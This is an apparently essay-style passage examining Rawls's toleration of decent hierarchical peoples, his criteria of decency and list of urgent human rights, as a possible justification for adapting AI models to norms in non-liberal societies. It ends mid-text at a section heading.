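# Rawls's toleration of decent hierarchical peoples as a model for AI deployed in non-liberal societies

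## Rawls's law of peoples and the question it raises for AI

The law of peoples is a theory of justice between societies that the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) set out in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Its most disputed part concerns societies that are not liberal democracies. Rawls held that liberal societies should accept some of them as equals, without sanctions or pressure to become liberal, provided that they meet a standard he called decency. Companies that build AI models face a related choice, because their products reach users in countries whose laws and customs are not liberal. Some companies adapt their products to fit. Rawls wrote nothing about this, but his detailed liberal account of when to accept non-liberal arrangements is a natural place to look for a justification of such adaptation.

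### Political liberalism at home

Rawls built the law of peoples out of political liberalism, his earlier theory of a single society. That theory starts from the fact that members of a free society arrive at different religious, philosophical and moral views, and go on disagreeing however long they argue. Rawls thought this happens because the evidence is complex and careful people weigh it differently, not because people are stupid or argue in bad faith. He called this lasting disagreement the fact of reasonable pluralism. He called a view that covers the whole of life, such as Catholicism or Kant's moral philosophy, a comprehensive doctrine.

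Rawls argues that if many such doctrines are reasonable, it is unreasonable to use state power to repress the ones we do not hold. He had in mind the history of Christian persecution, from the fourth century through the Inquisition and the Wars of Religion. But a state still has to justify its laws to people who share no religion or philosophy. Rawls's answer was public reason, the practice of justifying basic political decisions by reasons that others can share whatever their doctrine. A legislator who wants to limit who may hold office cannot rely on scripture alone. The legislator needs an argument that a citizen of another faith, or of none, could reasonably accept as a free and equal person, and not because that citizen is too weak to object.

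Rawls thought that citizens with different doctrines, such as Catholics and Kantians, could support the same constitution, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. He called this an overlapping consensus and contrasted it with a truce, which lasts only as long as the balance of power holds.

Rawls used a thought experiment, the original position, to work out what the constitution should contain. In it, representatives must choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, sex, talents or religion. Someone who may belong to a small sect has good reason to choose freedom of worship. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the representatives would choose liberal principles, and he later allowed that a family of liberal views is reasonable. Every view in the family lists basic rights, gives them priority over the general good,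 and assures citizens the means to use them.

This first version of the thought experiment assumes a single closed society that people enter by birth and leave by death. The society has no neighbors, so the thought experiment yields no principles for dealing with other societies.

### From one society to many

Rawls developed his account of international justice slowly. *A Theory of Justice* has a few pages on just war. On February 12, 1993, he gave an Oxford Amnesty Lecture on international justice, which was published that year as an essay. *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls, 1993) already made the argument in two steps, placing first liberal societies and then hierarchical ones in the original position. Rawls was never satisfied with the essay. He reworked the material in seminars at Princeton in 1995, rewrote it in 1997 and 1998, and published it as a book together with a long essay on public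 reason.

The book applies the original position again at a second level, where the parties represent whole peoples instead of individual persons. The veil hides facts such as the territory size, population and relative strength of the people each party represents. In the first of two hypothetical agreements, representatives of liberal peoples agree on principles. In the second, representatives of decent peoples consider the same principles from their own standpoint and, Rawls argued, accept them too.

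Liberal peoples settle the content of the law of peoples before decent peoples are consulted because, as Rawls explains, he is working out the foreign policy of a liberal people. He considers the decent peoples' point of view to check that this policy is also reasonable from outside liberalism, not to prescribe principles of justice for them. The theory therefore tells liberals how to treat certain societies but leaves open how those societies ought to be run, which matters for anyone who borrows it for another purpose.

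Rawls also distinguished peoples from states. For him, a liberal people has a government that answers to its citizens and serves their fundamental interests, and is not a tool of hidden corporate power. Its citizens share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", the sense of belonging together that makes them want a common government. It also has a moral character, in that it offers fair terms to other peoples and keeps them if the others do. In the traditional theory of international relations, a state pursues its own interests and claims the sovereign powers to go to war for reasons of policy and to treat its own population as it likes. Rawls denied both powers. The respect that he thought peoples owe one another therefore does not extend to every government that controls a territory.

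The principles that the parties agree on are mostly familiar from international law. The essay of 1993 had seven, and the book added the last of these eight:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples are to respect this.
2. Peoples must keep the treaties they make.
3. Peoples have equal standing, and each takes part in making any agreement that binds it.
4. Peoples are not to intervene in one another's affairs.
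5. Peoples may fight in self-defense and for no other reason.
6. Peoples are to honor human rights.
7. Peoples are to observe certain limits in how they fight.
8. Peoples are to assist societies whose circumstances keep them from a just or decent regime.

Rawls's fourth principle, non-intervention, can conflict with his sixth, honoring human rights. He allowed intervention where a government gravely violates human rights, but he counted far fewer rights as human rights than citizens of a liberal democracy enjoy.

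The Society of Peoples consists of all the peoples that follow these principles in dealing with one another. Rawls sorted societies into five types to show which ones belong to it.

| Type of society | What defines it | Its standing |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | A reasonably just constitutional democracy | Member |
| Decent people | Not liberal, but peaceful; honors human rights and gives its members a substantial role in political decisions, for example through groups | Member, on equal terms |
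| Outlaw state | Refuses to comply with the Law of Peoples | Others may defend themselves against it and, in grave cases, intervene |
| Burdened society | History, poverty or lack of resources keeps it from becoming liberal or decent | Others owe it assistance |
| Benevolent absolutism | Honors human rights but gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions | Not a member, though it may defend itself |

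Rawls left room for several kinds of decent people but described only one in detail, the decent hierarchical people, whose rulers must consult the groups that make up the society. His only example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. A benevolent absolutism (the last row of the table) may be peaceful, orderly and respectful of human rights, but it still falls outside the Society of Peoples because its members have no real say in how they are governed.

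Rawls holds that liberal peoples owe decent peoples toleration, by which he means accepting them as equal members in good standing rather than merely putting up with them. Citizens of liberal societies may still criticize a decent people, but their governments may not use sanctions or other pressure to make it liberal.

### What the question is for AI

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to what people type. Users leave most things unsaid, so much of what the model does rests on guesses. If someone asks for a wedding menu without mentioning a country or religion, the model will either include wine or leave it out. A model's default is what it does or assumes when the user has not said what they want. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains defaults in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on its published rules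 for model behavior. The commentary distinguishes defaults, which users and outside developers can override, from hard rules, which they cannot.

Localization means changing a model's language, manner, assumptions or permitted content for one country. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) described this as speaking local languages, respecting local laws and reflecting "cultural norms and values". One pilot adapts ChatGPT to the curriculum of students in Estonia, a liberal democracy, and so does not raise the kind of difficulty Rawls had in view. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was building a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates, which is a harder case.

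Rawls's theory raises the question of whether a developer may treat the norms of a non-liberal but decent society as justified for users there.

"Justified" has to be read in a modest sense. Rawls thought a decent people's institutions were good enough for liberal peoples to owe that people respect as an equal, even though they were not fully just. A developer who relied on him would claim that the local norm falls within the range a liberal can accept, without having to call it correct, and that building a model to follow it in that society is therefore consistent with liberal principles.

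That is a different question from whether following local rules is prudent or profitable. A company may obey a law it thinks unjust because its local staff could be arrested, because the market is large, or because it believes people there are better off with a restricted product than with none. These reasons can apply in an outlaw state as well as in a decent society, so they can't be used to distinguish the two. Conversely, many norms have no law behind them, such as how to address an older relative or what to assume about a household, and a developer must still decide whether the model should follow them. As a rough test of motive, if a company would drop a rule as soon as the government stopped enforcing it, the company was complying with the rule without accepting it.

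OpenAI's rules leave room for this distinction. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) bars localization in ChatGPT from overriding any principle above the level of a "guideline", the kind that a user can change most easily, but makes an exception for "legal compliance". OpenAI will therefore give way to a law where it will not give way to a custom. The exception doesn't settle whether the law deserves obedience, which Rawls's theory would have to do to be useful here.

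### Gabriel's paper and the work since

The link between Rawls's international theory and AI goes back at least to Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked whose values should guide alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel started from reasonable pluralism. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else of it by evidence and argument, so building a powerful technology on that theory would impose it on those who disagree. The task is therefore to find a fair way for people who will not agree on morality as a whole to choose principles for AI.

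Gabriel refers briefly to Rawls's book on peoples at this point, noting that political liberals accept that non-liberal societies may endorse principles of justice through their own overlapping consensus. Gabriel adds that people then live under principles they have themselves endorsed, which largely avoids domination. For AI, this would mean aligning a system with the principles of the society where it operates, as long as those principles have "the right kind of support".

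Gabriel's wording implies more agreement than Rawls's theory requires. A decent hierarchical people must consult its members, but they need not all endorse its principles. A religious minority may be consulted through the proper body, be overruled, and live under principles it never accepted. If the case for following local norms is that everyone there has agreed to them, it isn't enough that the society is decent in Rawls's sense.

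Gabriel thought that aligning AI with domestic principles "can only succeed up to a point", and gave three reasons for seeking more global ones. Conceptions of justice vary greatly between societies, and unless we embrace a naive relativism, not all of them can be acceptable, and governing a territory can't by itself give someone the right to decide how AI is used there. Some practices are also oppressive even where most people support them, and AI may need constraints against them. Rawls would have agreed that some conceptions of justice are unacceptable, since his standard of decency is meant to separate the societies that should be tolerated from those that shouldn't.

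Another reason is that societies whose principles are each harmless on their own may still clash. Ordinary moral disagreement between groups has often led to strife, and Gabriel concluded that some broader agreement is necessary. This is a weaker objection to Rawls than to simply following local values everywhere, because his peoples share a broader agreement, the eight principles, which they can keep while they differ at home.

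The remaining reason is technical, and it is the most dated. Gabriel expected advanced AI to be a global technology that would be hard to divide by country, much as the Internet kept its basic protocols despite local government intervention. Developers have since learned to adapt AI to individual countries to a considerable extent. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adds further training to its model for each market instead of retraining it. The comparison with the Internet still holds in part, because countries share the underlying model and the rules that OpenAI declares binding everywhere.

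Gabriel looked for the global principles in human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, but he also raised doubts about this approach. Rights not to be harmed are widely accepted but leave much undecided. Rights to goods and services give more guidance, but fewer people support them. Human rights doctrine also deals mainly with what states owe individuals, so it is unclear what it requires of a machine. Gabriel thought it might be too early to speak of a worldwide consensus on AI principles.

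Later work has mostly drawn on other parts of Rawls, or not on Rawls at all. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel applied egalitarian justice to AI within a society, arguing that AI systems should meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and attend to the worst-off. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argued that the principles for AI should come from fair processes and that the people AI systems affect are owed a justification. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examined three leading methods (crowdsourcing, training on human ratings of a model's answers, and training on a written set of principles) and found that none gives a model's answers political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. *Artificial Persons* (2026) uses Rawls's account of citizens to examine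 whether an AI without sentience could have a sense of justice. Few authors, if any, have applied the category of decent peoples to AI, so the case for or against doing so must draw largely on Rawls and his critics.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) make the proposal closest in structure to a standard of decency. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, they argue for a fixed floor for all models, consisting of competence within the bounds of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, they would let language, conventions, defaults and many value tradeoffs vary. They defend the floor by pointing to how societies with different values have fared, whereas Rawls asked what other peoples could reasonably accept. Because they include lawfulness in the floor, they also leave open the hardest case, in which the illiberal norm is itself the law. Under Rawls's theory, the answer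 would depend on whether the society that passed the law is decent.

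## The two criteria of decency and the consultation hierarchy

A developer who wanted to rely on Rawls would first have to find out whether the society in question is decent. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls gives two criteria for a decent hierarchical people and describes the consultation procedure it must have. Together they form a test of a whole society. Facts about its foreign policy, laws, officials and institutions determine whether it has equal standing in the Society of Peoples or some lesser position. A liberal democracy would also pass, because the criteria don't require a society to be illiberal.

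| Condition | What to look at | What a society is if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| It has no aggressive aims | Its wars, and how it seeks influence abroad | An outlaw state |
| Its law secures the urgent human rights | The laws, and how police and courts apply them | An outlaw state, or a burdened society if circumstances hold it back |
| Its law imposes real moral duties | Whether members can see a shared purpose in what they must do | A system of command by force, such as a slave society |
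| Its officials sincerely and not unreasonably believe that the law serves a common good idea of justice | How judges and officials defend the law in public | A system of command by force |
| It has a consultation hierarchy | Who gets a hearing, and whether it can change a decision | A benevolent absolutism, if it honors human rights |

Rawls counts the consultation procedure in the last row as part of the second criterion, not as a third, because he holds that a legal system guided by a common good idea of justice must include one.

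### Peace abroad and law at home

The first criterion concerns a people's aims as well as its conduct, so a state that keeps the peace only because its army is weak does not meet it. A decent people pursues its aims abroad through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. It may seek religious influence, but only in ways that respect other societies' independence and their religious and civil liberties. Rawls contrasts such a people with the leading European states during the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

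The second criterion has three parts. The law must secure for everyone a short list of urgent human rights, including freedom from slavery and some freedom of religion. It must impose real moral duties on everyone in the territory. And the officials who run the legal system must believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that a common-good idea of justice guides it.

Rawls took the parts about duties and sincerity from the legal philosopher Philip Soper. *Obligation and Mutual Respect* (Fischer, 1985), a review of Soper's book, illustrates the puzzle behind them with a mugger and a tax collector. Both take our money whether we like it or not, yet we respond to the mugger with outrage and to the tax collector with a certain irritated respect. Soper explained the difference by arguing that law creates a duty to obey when having some legal system is better than having none and the people in charge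 are sincerely trying to govern justly, even if they don't succeed. According to *Soper, Philip* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, the duty holds even where a citizen might reasonably think the official view of justice is wrong-headed.

Rawls kept the distinction between duties and commands. A slave obeys a command to avoid a whipping, while a farmer who pays a tithe to a state church may think the rate too high and still regard paying it as a duty that members of the society owe one another. But Rawls dropped Soper's definition of law, under which a system of pure force would not count as law. He needed to claim only that the law of the American South before the Civil War was not decent, and he did not want to argue that the South had no legal system.

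A common good idea of justice is a society's shared view of what its law is for, and it must take account of everyone's fundamental interests. Rawls distinguishes it from a common aim, which is what the society as a whole is trying to achieve. Some societies have only a set of "special priorities" instead of a single aim. Mandle and Reidy (2014) explain in *Common good idea of justice* that the aim may determine which opportunities are open to whom, for example by reserving high office for followers of the state religion, but the common good idea assigns basic rights to everyone and limits what the society may do to pursue that aim.

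Suppose a government wants a more pious nation and calculates that building a great shrine on the herders' best pasture would greatly increase devotion. If its only rule were to maximize piety, it would build the shrine. Under a common good idea of justice, it must first hear the herders, count their livelihood among the interests the law exists to protect, and look for a plan that respects both that livelihood and the nation's piety.

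### How officials show that they are sincere

Nobody can inspect a judge's beliefs, so Rawls looks for evidence of them in conduct. Officials must be willing to defend the law's requirements publicly in court. Soper had argued that discussion helps ensure that a belief is honest, since people deceive themselves easily.

Fischer doubted that honesty matters so much. He imagined several rulers, three of whom impose apartheid. The first acts out of self-interest and does not think apartheid morally justified. The second sincerely thinks it right, knows that it severely harms black people, and will gladly explain his reasoning to them. Fischer could not see why this ruler's sincerity or willingness to talk would give a black subject any duty to obey. He was less sure about the third ruler, who sincerely believes that apartheid is good for black people too. Fischer proposed that officials must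 believe both that their orders are justified and that those orders do not severely burden any class.

Rawls's version handles these cases better than Soper's. The ruler who knowingly harms black people lacks a conception of justice that takes account of everyone's interests. The ruler who thinks they benefit is sincere, but Rawls also requires the belief to be not unreasonable. He says that officials cannot reasonably think the law follows the common good idea of justice while it systematically violates human rights.

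This answer depends heavily on the list of rights. Suppose officials sincerely believe that members of one ethnic group are happier in manual trades, and close the universities to them. If no right on the list covers universities, Rawls has little basis for calling the belief unreasonable, except the quality of the officials' replies when the group's representatives disagree. A cynical judge can also write a well-argued opinion, so public defense of the law exposes officials who refuse to give reasons much more reliably than it exposes those who give reasons they do not believe.

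### Why members count first as members of groups

Rawls calls a decent hierarchical people "associationist" because persons take part in its public life as members of groups, whereas a liberal state treats them first as citizens. The groups may be associations, corporations or estates (social orders, such as landowners). Each group has a body in the consultation hierarchy, the set of bodies that the rulers must hear and answer before they decide.

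Rawls offers, without endorsing it, a defense of this arrangement that a decent people might give, drawn from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. On this view, when each citizen has one vote, people's interests shrink toward their private economic concerns and the bonds of community suffer. When people act through their group, they consider the broader interests of political life. In an essay of 1817 that Rawls quotes, Hegel complained about a draft constitution for the kingdom of Württemberg that would give the vote to a man of twenty-five because his land brought in 200 guilders a year. Hegel thought a man's worth in the civil order comes from his office, his position or a skill in his craft that his fellow citizens recognize. He nevertheless supported the constitution, which a liberal king had proposed, against the conservative estates who opposed it.

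In *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* (1843), Marx copied out Hegel's later statement of the view and attacked it almost line by line. Hegel wanted society to appoint its deputies through its existing associations, communities and corporations, instead of dissolving into "atomic units" for a single vote. Marx replied that this makes political right a privilege of corporations, when it ought to belong to people as members of the state. A weaver who holds a right through the weavers' guild could lose it if the guild's position weakened, or if the weaver's position in the guild did.

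Hegel's argument has some force in practice. A farmers' association knows more about irrigation than individual voters do, and it can keep pressing a claim year after year. But Rawls thinks liberal democracy is the better arrangement, so his case requires only that responsible people could hold Hegel's view in good faith.

### The six guidelines for consultation

Rawls gives six guidelines for consultation while describing Kazanistan, his imaginary Muslim country, which he says satisfies them "quite closely".

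1. The rulers must consult all groups. This stops them from hearing only the groups that already agree with them.
2. Each member of the people must belong to a group. Otherwise a government could consult every group and still ignore people who are in none, such as landless laborers.
3. The body that represents a group must contain at least some of the group's own members, who know and share its fundamental interests. This rules out a body made up entirely of guardians, such as officials of the majority religion who speak for a minority. "At least some" is a low bar. For people with a history of oppression, such as women, Rawls suggests that a majority of the body should come from those whose rights were violated.
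4. The rulers must weigh what each body says, officials must justify the decision if called upon, and consultation must be able to influence the outcome. This keeps the procedure from becoming a ceremony.
5. The rulers should decide according to the country's special priorities. One of Kazanistan's is to be a decent Muslim people that respects its religious minorities. A ruler who must show how a decision serves a known priority has less room for whim or for favoring the rich. Rawls expects minorities to care less about some priorities but to understand why they matter.
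6. The priorities must fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, with fair terms that are spelled out. This prevents the rulers from loading one group with open-ended burdens for a goal it may not share.

According to Rawls, the first three conditions ensure that the fundamental interests of all groups are considered in the consultation. He concedes that the whole conception is imprecise.

Rawls does not mention elections in any of the six guidelines. In a later summary of what decency means, he writes that "elected bodies" represent the groups, but he does not say who elects them. He also remarks that members often express dissent when a group's representatives are being selected, which suggests some kind of choice within the group. Because he does not specify how representatives must be chosen, a chief who inherited his seat and a delegate whom the members can replace may both satisfy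 the third guideline.

### Why the criteria are a list

Rawls says that the two criteria do not follow from a definition of decency. He lists and explains them, then leaves readers to judge whether a people that meets them deserves acceptance. He conjectures that most, though not all, reasonable citizens of a liberal society would say yes. He does not deduce the criteria because a deduction would need a premise about human nature, for example that all persons have equal worth in the eyes of God, and many decent peoples might reject such a premise as liberal or distinctively Western. He also does not want to derive them from a theory of practical reason, although he acknowledges a large debt to Kant.

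The drawback is that Rawls cannot prove wrong a critic who thinks the list is too short. He can only ask the critic to reflect further. In *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, Shang (2021) agrees that liberals should tolerate some non-liberal societies but wants stricter criteria, arguing that the present ones also let in repressive regimes. Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's *Collected Papers*, argues in his book *Rawls* that the decent hierarchical society is a theoretical construct made to define how far liberal toleration should go. If Freeman is right, revising the criteria moves the limit of toleration, and the argument has to be about whether the new limit is better.

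Rawls also requires that a decent people's religion or philosophy be "not fully unreasonable", which again calls for judgment. A fully reasonable doctrine supports full and equal liberty of conscience, and a fully unreasonable one denies that liberty entirely. Traditional doctrines that allow some liberty of conscience, but not full or equal liberty, lie between the two. A state church that reserves high office for its own members but lets everyone else worship in peace belongs in this middle category. A church that has people jailed for praying at home does not, because Rawls insists that a decent society persecute no religion and that believers be able to practice without fear. Beyond that, he does not say how much liberty is enough.

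Later writers use the phrase more broadly. Pietro Maffettone, in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, applies it to peoples as well as doctrines, because decent peoples respect human rights, let their members contribute to politics and accept the same international principles as liberal peoples. Freeman, in *Rawls*, calls them reasonable to a degree, since they act from moral motives and a sense of justice. On that reading, reasonableness depends partly on where one lives, because a citizen of a democracy who held the same non-liberal beliefs would be unreasonable for rejecting the terms on which free and equal citizens cooperate. Ranjoo Seodu Herr treats decent non-liberal peoples simply as reasonable. Rawls was more guarded and said he did not call doctrines reasonable if they deny full and equal liberty of conscience, so anyone who borrows his argument can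 make only the weaker claim.

### Three invented societies

A mountain kingdom has an established Buddhist church. Only Buddhists may become ministers, and there are no national elections. The kingdom trades with its neighbors and claims none of their land, and its courts protect everyone's life, property and worship. The monasteries, farmers, herders, merchants, women and Hindu minority each have their own body, which meets every spring with delegates its members choose. One year the king proposes to close all markets on holy days. The herders' delegates object that milk spoils, and the ministry exempts fresh food. The Hindu delegates object that their traders will lose income for festivals they do not keep. The ministry answers in writing that a shared day of rest is one of the kingdom's stated priorities. It keeps the law but lowers market fees for Hindu traders. This kingdom meets both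 criteria of decency. It is unequal, and the Hindu traders live under a rule they opposed, but the ministry heard their objection, gave reasons for its decision and made a concession.

A society can meet the criteria of decency as a whole and still have individual laws that are not justified. Even in Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent society, judges come to agree that some norms about women conflict with the country's own common good idea of justice. An AI developer who had established that a country is decent would therefore still have to ask whether its officials could defend the particular norm at issue.

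An island state under a council of experts is just as peaceful. Its courts are fair, nobody goes hungry, and all religions have the same standing, which is more than the kingdom offers. The council surveys the population every year about housing and health and acts on the results. But the island has no body in which anyone can object to a policy and demand a reason, so it is a benevolent absolutism. The surveys do not change this, because people who fill them in supply information but take no part in the decision.

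A Hindu trader might well prefer the island, and ranking the kingdom above it would be strange if the measure were welfare or religious freedom. The ranking makes more sense if the measure is whether members have a share in making the law. Shang argues that where a government takes different voices into account over a long period, the political arrangement can begin to count as the people's collective choice. The island's arrangement does not count as one because its members had no part in choosing it.

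A hypothetical republic has a council for every trade, region and faith, and every citizen belongs to one. Once a year the delegates hear the president's plan and pledge their support, while clerks note who hesitates. The republic satisfies the first two guidelines and probably the third, but it fails the fourth because nothing a delegate says can change the plan. Rawls warns of this in a footnote on Islamic political institutions, saying that the caliph often consulted to obtain a commitment of loyalty, or sometimes to discern the strength of the opposition. He cites no evidence for the remark, and rulers of any religion or none can use councils in the same way. The republic is a benevolent absolutism if it honors human rights and leaves the hesitant delegates alone, but it is an outlaw state if it imprisons them without trial.

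The kingdom and the republic could look much alike to a visitor, since both have councils, delegates and speeches. To tell them apart, an observer would need several years of records and would check whether proposals changed after objections and whether delegates who objected kept their seats.

### Who decides what the groups are

Rawls does not say who draws up the list of groups. If the rulers do, they can follow the guidelines and still arrange the result in advance. They could put tenants and landlords in one farmers' body, where the landlords, who have more time and schooling, would do most of the talking. They could also spread an ethnic minority over six trade bodies, leaving it without a majority in any of them. Rawls's remedy for oppressed groups helps only after someone with authority has recognized that the group was oppressed.

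This is harder to correct because Rawls asks the bodies to protect the interests that the society's own idea of justice counts as important. If the society doesn't count schooling in a minority's language as an important interest, no body has to speak for it, and officials can sincerely report that they consulted everyone. The list of human rights is the only check that does not depend on the society's own view.

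Democracies have a version of this problem, since whoever draws the electoral districts may draw them unfairly. But voters can vote against the people who drew the map, while a member of a consultation hierarchy has to complain through the group whose boundaries are in dispute. Rawls imagines that Kazanistan has changed its hierarchy from time to time to make it more sensitive to its people's needs. A decent people seems to need a regular way for members to ask for a new body, but his guidelines do not include one.

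### The person whom no group represents

Suppose a schoolteacher in the mountain kingdom grew up Buddhist but no longer believes. He is not a farmer, herder or merchant, but the second guideline requires that he belong to a group, so the registrar leaves him on the roll of the nearest monastery, whose delegates argue for laws he rejects. He can dissent when the group selects its delegates, but the other members outvote him. The rulers therefore never hear what he thinks, although everyone in the kingdom is formally represented.

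Wu, in *Rawlsian Toleration among Peoples and Its Critics*, quotes the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan's complaint that tolerating decent peoples "lets down dissenting individual members". Wu answers on Rawls's behalf that dissenters keep their basic human rights and have an institutional way to express their opinions. This answer is fair for the Hindu traders, who have a body of their own, but much weaker for the unbeliever, who has to express his opinions through people who disagree with him.

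The kingdom could create one more body for everyone who fits nowhere else. But atheists, recent converts and people who have quarreled with their clan may have little in common, and under the third guideline a group's representatives should share its fundamental interests. The kingdom could also let individuals petition the rulers directly. Rawls does not forbid this, though it would move the kingdom some way toward treating persons as citizens first.

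Rawls does offer the unbelieving schoolteacher a way out, since he holds that a hierarchical society must allow emigration and help people to leave because its religious freedom may be unequal. Critics may object that this right is pointless unless another country will admit the emigrant. Rawls replies that many rights depend on someone else's cooperation, as the right to marry depends on finding a willing spouse. The comparison is only partly apt, because failing to find a spouse doesn't change a person's political voice, whereas the schoolteacher wants to leave partly because he has none. If no country gives him a visa, he stays in a society that passes Rawls's test of decency, with the monastery's delegates as his only representatives.

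## The human rights a decent society must secure

Consultation leaves some people outvoted and a few, like the unbelieving schoolteacher, with nobody to speak for them. Their remaining protection is a set of rights that the rulers must honor whatever the outcome of the consultation. Rawls called these rights urgent and kept them few so that peoples without a liberal tradition could accept them. The exact number is hard to establish because the main text of *The Law of Peoples* gives a short list, while a footnote implies a much longer one.

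### The short list

In the main text, Rawls names rights under four headings:

- Life, including security and the means of subsistence. Rawls takes subsistence to include minimum economic security, because people cannot make sensible use of any liberty without some economic means.
- Liberty, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, together with enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought. Liberty of conscience need not be equal.
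- Personal property.
- Formal equality, meaning that officials treat similar cases similarly.

Formal equality requires officials to apply a rule consistently, but it does not restrict the rule's content. If the law gives a daughter half of a son's inheritance, a judge respects formal equality by giving every daughter half and violates it by giving a minister's daughter a full share and a farmer's daughter half.

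Rawls introduces the list with the word "among", which suggests it is incomplete. He later adds the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide. The duty to allow emigration is not on the list, although his 1993 essay, reprinted in the anthology *Global Justice*, had counted both emigration and freedom of association as human rights.

Every citizen of a liberal society has these rights as part of a larger set, while people in a decent hierarchical society hold them as members of groups, as rights that enable them to carry out their duties in those groups. Rawls argued in the 1993 essay that this difference does not matter as long as the law guarantees the rights. For example, a farmer's ox is equally safe whether the court recognizes him as its owner because he is a citizen or because he is a member of the farmers' estate.

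Rawls's list is shorter than the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But Katzer (2022) points out in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples* that it is longer than the usual lists of peremptory norms, the few rules of international law that states may not change. Those norms prohibit genocide, slavery and torture, among other things, but do not include rights to personal property or liberty of conscience.

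### What the rights are for

Rawls gives the urgent human rights three roles in the Law of Peoples:

1. A people must honor them for its political institutions and its law to count as decent.
2. If a people honors them, other peoples have no justification for forceful intervention, which for Rawls includes diplomatic and economic sanctions as well as military force.
3. They limit how far peoples may differ from one another and still belong to the Society of Peoples.

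A society must honor these rights to be decent, but honoring them is not enough. A benevolent absolutism is not decent, but because it honors the rights, other peoples may not impose sanctions on it. Rawls holds that the rights bind every society, including outlaw states and others whose governments reject them, so a dictator cannot escape them by appealing to local custom.

Some philosophers think Rawls defines human rights as those rights whose serious violation could justify intervention by force. Katzer doubts this. Rawls holds that force is unjustified against a people that honors these rights, but it does not follow that force is justified whenever a people violates one. Katzer also finds it implausible that protecting the practice of one particular religion could justify coercion, even though freedom of religion is on Rawls's list.

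This disagreement matters to an AI developer, which has no army and imposes no sanctions. If the rights were only grounds for intervention, a developer could learn little from them. But they also limit which differences between peoples are acceptable, and that is closer to what a developer needs. OpenAI's red-line principles, which it applies in every country, have a similar purpose.

### Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration

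The longer list comes from note 23 in the book's section on human rights, where Rawls sorts the articles of the Universal Declaration. He calls one class "human rights proper", with examples such as Article 3, on life, liberty and security, and Article 5, on torture. He adds that Articles 3 to 18 may all belong in this class, "pending certain questions of interpretation". A further class contains obvious implications of these rights, such as the conventions against genocide and apartheid. He sets apart Article 1, on equal dignity, as a liberal aspiration, and thinks Articles 22 and 23, on social security and equal pay, presuppose particular institutions.

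Articles 3 to 18 contain much that the short list does not mention. Article 7 gives everyone a right to equal protection of the law without discrimination. Article 16 gives men and women equal rights during marriage and when it ends, and Article 18 includes the freedom to change one's religion. Other articles cover arbitrary arrest, fair trials, privacy, movement within a country and asylum. Stopping at Article 18 leaves out freedom of expression (Article 19), assembly and association (Article 20), and taking part in government through elections (Article 21). Rawls had reason to stop there, since a decent hierarchical people need not have elections or free speech in the liberal sense.

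Suppose a peaceful country has a good consultation hierarchy and the laws in the table below. Whether it is decent depends on which list of human rights Rawls meant.

| Law | Under the short list | Under Articles 3 to 18, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| A husband can end a marriage by declaration, but a wife must convince a court | Permitted, if courts treat all wives alike | Violates Article 16 |
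| Members of the state religion may stop worshipping but may not convert | Unclear, since Rawls does not say how much liberty of conscience is enough | Violates Article 18 |
| Villagers need a permit to move to the capital | Probably permitted, unless the permit ties them to an occupation | Violates Article 13 |
| Newspapers need a license | Permitted | Permitted, because Article 19 is outside the range |
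| The country holds no elections | Permitted | Permitted, because Article 21 is outside the range |

The country could qualify as decent under the short list, but under the long reading it violates three human rights, and consultation cannot make up for that.

However, the long reading cannot be right in every detail. Article 7 also protects people against discrimination "in violation of this Declaration", and Article 21 gives everyone the right of equal access to public service. A law that reserves high office for Muslims therefore seems to violate Article 7, yet Rawls's example of a decent people has such a law. He must have expected interpretation to weaken some of the articles.

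Most interpreters work from the short list. Katzer compares it with the Declaration and finds that it lacks a general ban on discrimination, full freedom of expression and equal votes. Audard (2006), in *Peace or Justice?*, describes a limited set of core rights that matches the short list. By contrast, Cuffaro (2007), in *Which Rights are Basic Rights?*, takes Articles 3 to 18 at face value and even suggests that Rawls would apply Article 2 to them, so that everyone would hold these rights without distinction of sex, religion or other status. That goes too far, because liberty of conscience without distinction of religion is equal liberty of conscience, which Rawls expressly does not require.

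Freeman's list in *Rawls* matches neither version. It includes freedom of movement, fair trials and protection against self-incrimination, which fit the long reading. It also includes some freedom of expression and association, which come after Article 18. Freeman adds that people need not hold all of these rights equally.

The articles are perhaps best read as detailing the rights on the short list, and no more strongly than the main text allows. Article 18 would then protect a believer from persecution without giving every faith the same standing, and the articles on arrest and trial would spell out what security and formal equality require. This reading fits Article 16 badly, because without equality between spouses the article guarantees little beyond free consent and the right to marry. Either Rawls made equal rights in marriage a condition of decency, which would matter a great deal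 to women in such societies, or he did not examine the article closely. Cuffaro reasonably observes that we should not expect much precision from a footnote.

### Whether the list is too thin

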